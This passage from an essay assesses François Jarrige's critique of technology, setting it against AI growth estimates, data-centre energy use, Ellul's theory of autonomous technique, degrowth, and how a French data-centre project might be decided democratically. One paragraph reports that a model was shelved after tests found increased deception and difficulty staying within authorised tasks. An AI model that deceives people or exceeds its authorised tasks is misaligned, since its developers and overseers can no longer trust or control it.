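Aghion's case rests on growth. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), he and Simon Bunel compare AI with electricity and the earlier spread of computers, and estimate that it could add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. A second method, based on the share of tasks that AI can perform and the savings on each, gives a much wider range, from 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68. An extra point a year would make an economy about 10 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, enough to pay for many hospitals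 or a good deal of insulation. Aghion and other economists have also found that French companies that adopted AI tended to employ more people afterwards, although some of those jobs may have come at the expense of competitors.

The accusation that Aghion ignores the consequences is too strong. He co-chaired the French government's commission on AI, which in March 2024 recommended large public investments but also called for negotiation with employees and more openness about AI's environmental costs. Jarrige could make the better criticism that the commission asked how France should adopt AI and hardly considered whether it should. But that would not address Aghion's estimates, and anyone who wants to slow AI down has to say what they would give up if those estimates are right.

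The sociologist Franck Cochoy defends AI on different grounds. In June 2025 he published "Pour l'antiluddisme" ("For anti-Luddism") in AOC, with a subtitle about welcoming AI among humans. By Jarrige's account, Cochoy sees Luddism as a threat and suggests that criticism of AI is a kind of human-centred prejudice, close to racism. Jarrige dismisses this as strange and abstract without really answering it. He may not need to, because a translator who objects to correcting a machine's drafts for lower pay is complaining about an employer, and that complaint doesn't depend on what we owe to machines.

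### Electricity and the rebound effect

In his essay on smart cities, Jarrige claims that digital technology already uses more energy than air travel. This is doubtful, because the fuel that aircraft burn contains several times as much energy as the electricity that digital equipment uses, although the two are closer in carbon emissions. The growth in digital technology's energy use is better evidence for his argument. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which was around 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption and slightly less than France uses in a year. The agency expected this to more than double, to about 945 terawatt-hours, by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI.

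More efficient chips and models may not reverse the trend because of the rebound effect, a rise in use that follows a gain in efficiency and cancels part or all of the saving. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million queries a day, and each query uses one unit of energy. If engineers halve the energy per query but the number of queries triples to 300 million, total energy use rises from 100 million units a day to 150 million.

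This is a rebound if people sent more queries because greater efficiency had made the answers cheaper or faster. If they would have sent 300 million anyway, the engineers saved 150 million units. We cannot tell from the agency's totals which is happening. The totals do show that efficiency has not been enough to keep consumption down, and a government that wants to cap consumption will have to impose a limit.

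AI could also save energy elsewhere, for example by making factories or power grids more efficient. The same agency calculated that widespread use of existing applications could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the energy-related total, more than data centres emit. But it saw nothing under way that would ensure this, and it warned that rebound effects could reduce the benefit. This supports Jarrige's view that technology does not remove the need for a policy, but it also shows that AI could contribute to one, a possibility his essay barely considers. *Pour une critique raisonnée de la technique et de l'internet* makes a similar complaint that academic critics of the internet neglect what people actually use it for, such as access to knowledge.

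### What happens when AI gets better

Carbonell's description of workers correcting AI's mistakes is the part of the argument that has aged worst. In a November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR estimated the length of tasks that AI models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with answers that evaluators could check. Most of these tasks involve software, so the result does not prove that AI has become as good at translating novels. But arguments against AI that rely on its mistakes now become outdated quickly.

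Even so, checking may remain a large part of the job. If a model succeeds at a long task only half the time, someone has to check each result. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

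This partly agrees with Carbonell, since people do more checking when machines produce more, but it does not show that the work has become worse. Designing an experiment to test a hypothesis takes skill, and a scientist with seven more hours a week may enjoy it, whereas a translator may just get more pages to correct at a lower rate per page. How the saved time is used depends on who controls the schedule. If the machine's translations become good enough to need no correction, the translator's problem will be unemployment, which Carbonell considers less important than the degradation of work.

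Jarrige's other claims do not depend on AI performing badly, and some become more pressing as it improves. Managers could use the machine tools Noble studied to take decisions away from machinists because the tools worked. With a more capable model, employers can reorganise more tasks and people have more reasons to use electricity. If AI produces the extra growth Aghion describes, someone will still have to decide how to share it. This does not show that AI will leave workers worse off. Jarrige's own view of technology implies that a strong union or a good law could produce a different result with the same software.

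A recent case, which Jarrige does not discuss, illustrates the distinction between stopping a product and changing a technological trajectory. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

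OpenAI stopped one product and says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but it continued to build more capable models of the same general kind. A finished AI model does not have to reach the public, but in this case the public waited only a few weeks longer for a successor. OpenAI also made the decision itself, and the public learned of it afterwards. Jarrige wants societies to debate such choices before they adopt a technology.

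The reported reasons for shelving the model raise the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. Jarrige's review of Carbonell uses the phrase "loss of control" to describe translators and journalists losing control of their creative work. In the smart-city essay, he warns that cyberattacks could disrupt all of a city's services at once. He takes no position in either text on whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. He knows the older literature on such fears, having edited extracts from Eugène Huzar's nineteenth-century book *La fin du monde par la science* ("The end of the world through science") with Jean-Baptiste Fressoz in 2008, but this is not evidence of his views on AI.

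## What does he take from Ellul and degrowth, and what do critics find missing?

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), who taught law in Bordeaux and wrote Protestant theology, is the most influential French theorist of lost control over technology. He argued that modern technique is autonomous and extends itself, which seems to contradict Jarrige's view that rival groups negotiate a technology's path. Yet Jarrige cites two of Ellul's books in the introduction to *Technocritiques* and published a chapter on him in 2020. Jarrige has also written about degrowth for more than a decade, and it gives him an ecological reason to choose some technologies over others. His critics on the left ask who would make that choice and how.

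### Ellul's autonomous technique

Ellul's thinking about technology began with Marx. According to a portrait in the magazine RDL, he first read Marx at 17, after the economic crisis put his father out of work, and Marx's account of alienation became his model for thinking about domination. *Concepts technique* explains that he later decided capital had been society's main illness only until the end of the First World War, when technique took its place.

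In *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), translated into English as *The Technological Society*, Ellul uses "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient available. Assembly lines, advertising campaigns and tax collection systems are all techniques in this sense. He calls technique autonomous because he thinks that politics, economics and morality no longer direct it. In his view, people, not machines, still make every decision, but under pressures that leave them little choice.

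Measurement is one such pressure. Once engineers have shown that one method yields more than another, Ellul thinks nobody chooses between them, any more than people choose whether four is greater than three. Urgency is another. Techniques cause problems, and people reach for a further technique because nothing else works fast enough. Cars bring traffic jams, so a city installs signals, then sensors, then software to coordinate them. Vandenbroeck, in *Société technicienne*, opens a comparison of Ellul and the theologian Paul Tillich by writing that people who face life-or-death problems use a remedy as soon as they find it and have no time to measure its repercussions. Engineers can also combine each new technique with all the existing ones, so the number of techniques grows faster and faster.

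*Le Bluff technologique* (1988) deals with the promises that accompany this growth. Ellul argues that every technical advance brings harms inseparable from its benefits, and that constant talk of technology's successes keeps people from asking about those harms. This is close to what Jarrige criticises as techno-solutionism. In the early 1980s Ellul had hoped that small computers might help people decentralise work and power, but by 1988 he thought they had missed the chance. Sociopedia's *Ellul, Jacques* explains that he believed elections and revolutions rarely change much, because the new rulers follow the same technical principles, and that he put his hopes in small communities based on cooperation and mutual aid.

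### When a choice hardens

Jarrige rejects the idea of technique in the singular. In his 2019 survey of the history of technology, he writes that technique has no essence and is an assemblage of materials, social relations and political and economic power, which changes from one period to another. One of his examples comes from the historian Andreas Malm's work on steam. In the 1820s and 1830s, British promoters were still planning large systems of dams and reservoirs that would have given mill owners in Lancashire and Scotland cheaper power than steam. But the owners would have had to manage the water together, and they worried that mills upstream would take too much or that their own mills could not expand later. They preferred steam, which cost more but left each of them independent.

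If Malm is right, measurement did not decide which method won, since steam cost more. Ellul could answer that steam was more efficient at giving an owner control over his factory. But if "efficient" covers whatever the winners wanted, his claim can never be wrong, and it no longer helps predict which technique will win.

The two views are easier to reconcile if autonomy results from earlier choices. Suppose a town can build a gas network for €100 million and run it for €5 million a year, or build another heating system for €60 million and run it for €4 million a year. Over twenty years, gas would cost €200 million and the alternative €140 million, so the town should choose the alternative. But if it builds the gas network anyway, perhaps because the gas company has allies on the council, keeping gas for the next twenty years will cost €100 million, while switching will still cost €140 million.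 The next council will therefore keep gas and may sincerely say that it has no choice.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner argues in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as equipment, investment and habits build up around their decision. He also shows that people may adopt a technology for reasons other than efficiency. In the 1880s the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago installed moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost, but allowed the company to replace the skilled moulders who had organised a union. The company abandoned the machines after three years, once the union had gone.

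Jarrige cites Winner's book in *Technocritiques* and, according to LIR3S, wrote an afterword to a French edition in 2021. But he does not propose Winner's reconciliation in his 2019 survey. The subtitle of his 2020 chapter on Ellul describes "an intellectual trajectory in the discordances of time". Christophe Charle, who supervised Jarrige's thesis, uses "discordance of time" to mean that people alive at the same moment can live at different historical rhythms. This suggests that a historian could use Ellul differently, by asking why the autonomy of technology seemed so plausible to a man who watched France modernise after 1945, without accepting it as a law.

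Some disagreement would remain under either approach. The *Guide technologue*, from the French engineering university UTC, lists inertia and lock-in separately from the autonomy of technique. The town can overcome inertia by paying an extra €40 million, but Ellul doubts that it would ever want to, because its citizens revere technique. In *Les Nouveaux Possédés* (1973), which Jarrige cites, he writes that the sacredness we have transferred to technique enslaves us, rather than technique itself. Here he is closest to Jarrige, because people who learned this reverence at a particular time can also unlearn it. But bans on products such as CFCs fit Ellul's theory too, since industry replaced one technique with another and carried on.

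### Degrowth and the choice of machines

In *Le Monde* in September 2021, Jarrige argued that massively cutting carbon dioxide emissions means reducing most of the material flows our lives depend on. He finds support in a minority of economists, above all the Romanian Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who proposed a "bioeconomics" aimed at reducing humanity's material footprint. Jarrige says economists set this work aside in the 1980s, amid promises of an immaterial economy.

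The need to cut carbon emissions does not by itself show that material use must fall. A country that replaces coal power with wind power can cut its emissions sharply while using more steel and copper. A better reason to reduce material use is that mining, waste and the destruction of habitats do harm even when the energy is clean. Jarrige co-wrote a 2019 article measuring the materials that the French economy used between 1830 and 2015. He and his co-authors ask in the subtitle whether this was "the history of a parasite".

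He has since written about degrowth mostly with others. He edited *Décroissances* ("Degrowths", 2023) with the economist Hélène Tordjman and wrote "Origins of French Degrowth" (2025) with the degrowth campaigner Vincent Liegey. The plural title of the 2023 book matches his description in *Le Monde* of rival conceptions of degrowth. In the same article he credits the philosopher Jacques Grinevald with inventing the word to counter greenwashing, although André Gorz had already used it in 1972.

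The link between degrowth and technology is clearest in what Jarrige takes from the Swedish anthropologist Alf Hornborg. For Hornborg, a machine is a physical thing as well as a design. It needs fuel, labour and maintenance for as long as it runs, so whoever installs it also commits to a flow of resources. A city built around cars, for example, needs energy, tarmac and steel every year. A fuel tax can reduce the amounts slightly, but residents still have to get to work, so the city can't cut much further without running trams or bringing jobs closer to homes.

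Hornborg adds that the flows are unequal, because machines save time and land in rich regions by using up the time and land of poorer ones. A Manchester cotton mill saved English labour and fields, but enslaved people grew much of its cotton on American land. Jarrige finds this approach illuminating, but Hornborg is more pessimistic than Jarrige, who speaks of choice. Hornborg denies that good institutions could redirect large modern technologies towards emancipation or extend them to everyone.

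Jarrige reports a similar argument from advocates of "soft" technology in the 1960s and 1970s. They held that taxes, laws and prices were not enough to regulate technical change, and that people had to question the type of technology itself. British electricity is a partial counterexample, because prices did influence which technologies were used. A carbon tax on power stations helped bring coal down from about two-fifths of the supply in 2012 to nothing by the end of 2024, although the government also subsidised wind farms and set a deadline for closing coal plants.

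### Low-tech tools and slowing down

Soft technology now goes by the English name "low-tech". Jarrige traces it to writers such as E. F. Schumacher, who called for "intermediate" technologies, and Ivan Illich, who called for "convivial" ones. They wanted small, decentralised equipment that used little energy and plenty of labour. Some of them believed for a time that computers met this description, much as Ellul did.

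*À quoi bon contester les nouvelles technologies*, a review of *Technocritiques*, contrasts high-tech, the basis of multinationals' power, with craft techniques that stay closer to people. Jarrige's examples blur this distinction. He notes that six million windmills pumped water in the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. Their designers used fluid dynamics, their rotors turned to follow the wind, and factories mass-produced them. He thinks nobody fully developed the potential of such machines, and he wants historians to look for more of them.

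He asks whether any technology can avoid unequal exchange and harm to the environment, but does not settle the question. Even the windmills needed iron and steel, which were made using ore and coal. Labour-intensive equipment also raises the question of who does the work. The Contretemps reviewer argues that women's history is largely one of exclusion from technology, and that women have won freedom partly by gaining access to it, for instance to reproductive techniques. A household that gives up its washing machine saves electricity, but someone has to wash the clothes by hand, and women have usually done that work.

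Slowing down requires no particular tool. Near the end of *Technocritiques* (p. 350), Jarrige asks whether people could feel free to reopen forgotten paths and give up those that lead to obvious dead ends. If choices become harder to reverse over time, as Winner says, a pause is useful because it prolongs the period when changing course costs little. The town could save €60 million by delaying its gas network for a year, if the council uses that time to compare the two systems. Residents would meanwhile spend another winter with their old heating.

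### Who are "we"?

The Contretemps reviewer makes the more basic objection that Jarrige never clearly defines "technique" or explains how it can dominate anyone. On this Marxist reading, capital dominated the workers, and machines were only its means. The Luddites attacked the machines because they were their masters' capital and breaking them was a good way to put pressure on the masters. When Jarrige writes that "we" have handed our lives over to machines and should choose to slow down, the reviewer asks who has the power to choose, since a factory's owners have it and most of its workers do not. The reviewer therefore wants oppressed groups to fight for access to technology and collective control over it, and regards "inaction" by everyone as an illusion.

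Jarrige's 2019 survey answers part of this, although he does not present it as a reply. He defines technique, if loosely, and insists that identifiable groups transformed the world, not humanity in general. Australian Aboriginal people and Indian peasants, he argues, do not share the responsibility of British cotton capitalists. His case for degrowth shows why collective control may not be enough. If workers took over a coal-fired power station and ran it as before, it would burn just as much coal.

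The complaint about "we" is harder to answer for the *Le Monde* article, where Jarrige writes of the contradictions in "our" ways of life without distinguishing people who fly every month from people who cannot afford to heat their homes. Anyone proposing a programme for using less has to make that distinction, because they must say who will use less.

### Objections from other technocritics

Criticism also comes from inside the technocritical current. Regnauld devotes a chapter of his 2026 book to "troubles in technocritique", and his introduction outlines the chapter's targets without naming Jarrige. He objects to people whose unspoken goal is a break with industrial modernity, and to people who respond to AI only by calling for a halt or a moratorium, without challenging the capitalist order that finances it. He fears that such positions encourage nostalgia and that reactionaries could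 exploit them. The first objection could apply to Jarrige's warm account of pre-industrial tools, but the second fits him poorly because he writes at length about how capital has shaped technology.

The Paris newspaper *Le Chiffon* attacks from the opposite side. Souriez.info's *Pourquoi faudrait-il s’en prendre à la « transition écologique »* (2025) reproduces Gary Libot's talk at the launch party for the paper's issue on the subject. Libot calls the ecological transition a sham that adds new industries on top of old ones. He counts among its hypocritical supporters the "impostors" of technocritique and degrowth whom universities put on the market of ideas.

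Libot names nobody. Jarrige is an academic who writes about both subjects, but he agrees with Libot's main point, and in February 2020 he published an article in *Le Monde* titled "Il n'y a pas de transition énergétique" ("There is no energy transition"). Other radicals find his work useful. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Machines arrière* refers readers to *Technocritiques* for the history of French workers' resistance. Jarrige also helped to examine Tourreilles's 2019 thesis, *De l'Encyclopédie des Nuisances à la pensée anti-industrielle*, which traces the anti-industrial movement to activists disappointed by May 1968 and to alarm about nuclear power and computing. Universities can study such a movement without discrediting its arguments, although a thesis does not stop the construction projects the movement opposes.

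### Who would decide on a data centre?

Mabi raises the most practical objection. *Technocritiques* recommends soft technologies and a slower pace, but Mabi finds nothing in it about how a society could decide democratically which devices it wants. He concedes that existing procedures are fragile. In 2013, for example, protesters prevented meetings in the public debate on Cigéo, a planned underground store for nuclear waste. Jarrige's distrust of consultations whose terms officials have set in advance explains why he would not simply recommend more of them, but not what should replace them.

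The "AI campus" that President Macron announced in February 2025 shows the difficulty. Its promoters chose Fouju, a village of a few hundred people south-east of Paris. Souriez.info gives its planned electrical capacity as 1.4 gigawatts, roughly that of a large nuclear reactor. Running at full power all year, the site would use about 12 terawatt-hours, nearly 3 per cent of France's electricity. Libot urged his audience to fight the project and dismissed the public debate due to start on 15 October 2025 as *fumeux* (woolly).

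The National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP), an independent public body, oversees such debates. Under the rules for large projects at the time, it could require a debate on whether a project should exist, order extra studies, and delay the later public inquiry until the debate was over, but it could not forbid the project. After a debate, it publishes a neutral account of the arguments, and the developer then announces whether it will continue and with what changes. The prefect, who represents the state, decides on the environmental permit after a further consultation under an independent commissioner, whose opinion is not binding. The mayor normally issues the building permit, within planning rules. Opponents can go to court, but judges rule only on whether a permit is legal and do not consider whether the country needs the data centre.

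Nobody in this sequence has to hold a vote. The state can consult local voters on a project that needs its permission, and it held such a vote in June 2016 on a new airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes. About 55 per cent of those who voted in the *département* (county) of Loire-Atlantique supported the airport. Opponents had occupied the site for years and said the government had drawn the electorate too narrowly. In January 2018 the government abandoned the project anyway. Anyone who welcomes that decision, as many technocritics do, needs to explain when an occupation should outweigh a vote.

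At Fouju, the result would probably depend on who could vote. The villagers would live beside the buildings, but people all over France would share the electricity grid and might use the AI. One group counted about fifteen local campaigns in December 2025, but Regnauld argues that such campaigns are not enough unless people also challenge the larger decisions that make data centres seem necessary. He wants democratic control over the design of technology, with unions and local authorities helping to establish what people need. He also wants a right not to digitise some activities, and social ownership of infrastructure.

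One procedure along these lines would begin with a national limit. If parliament allowed new data centres 20 terawatt-hours a year, Fouju would take more than half, so its promoters would have to show that their computing mattered more than a hospital network's or a university's. A citizens' assembly could rank the uses, parliament could vote on the ranking, and the village could keep a veto over the site. Jarrige proposes nothing so specific, but the procedure would suit his wish to debate technologies before adopting them, and it would answer Mabi better than a general call to slow down. However, it would give no vote to the people abroad who mine the metals for the servers, and Hornborg's argument implies that they should have a say.
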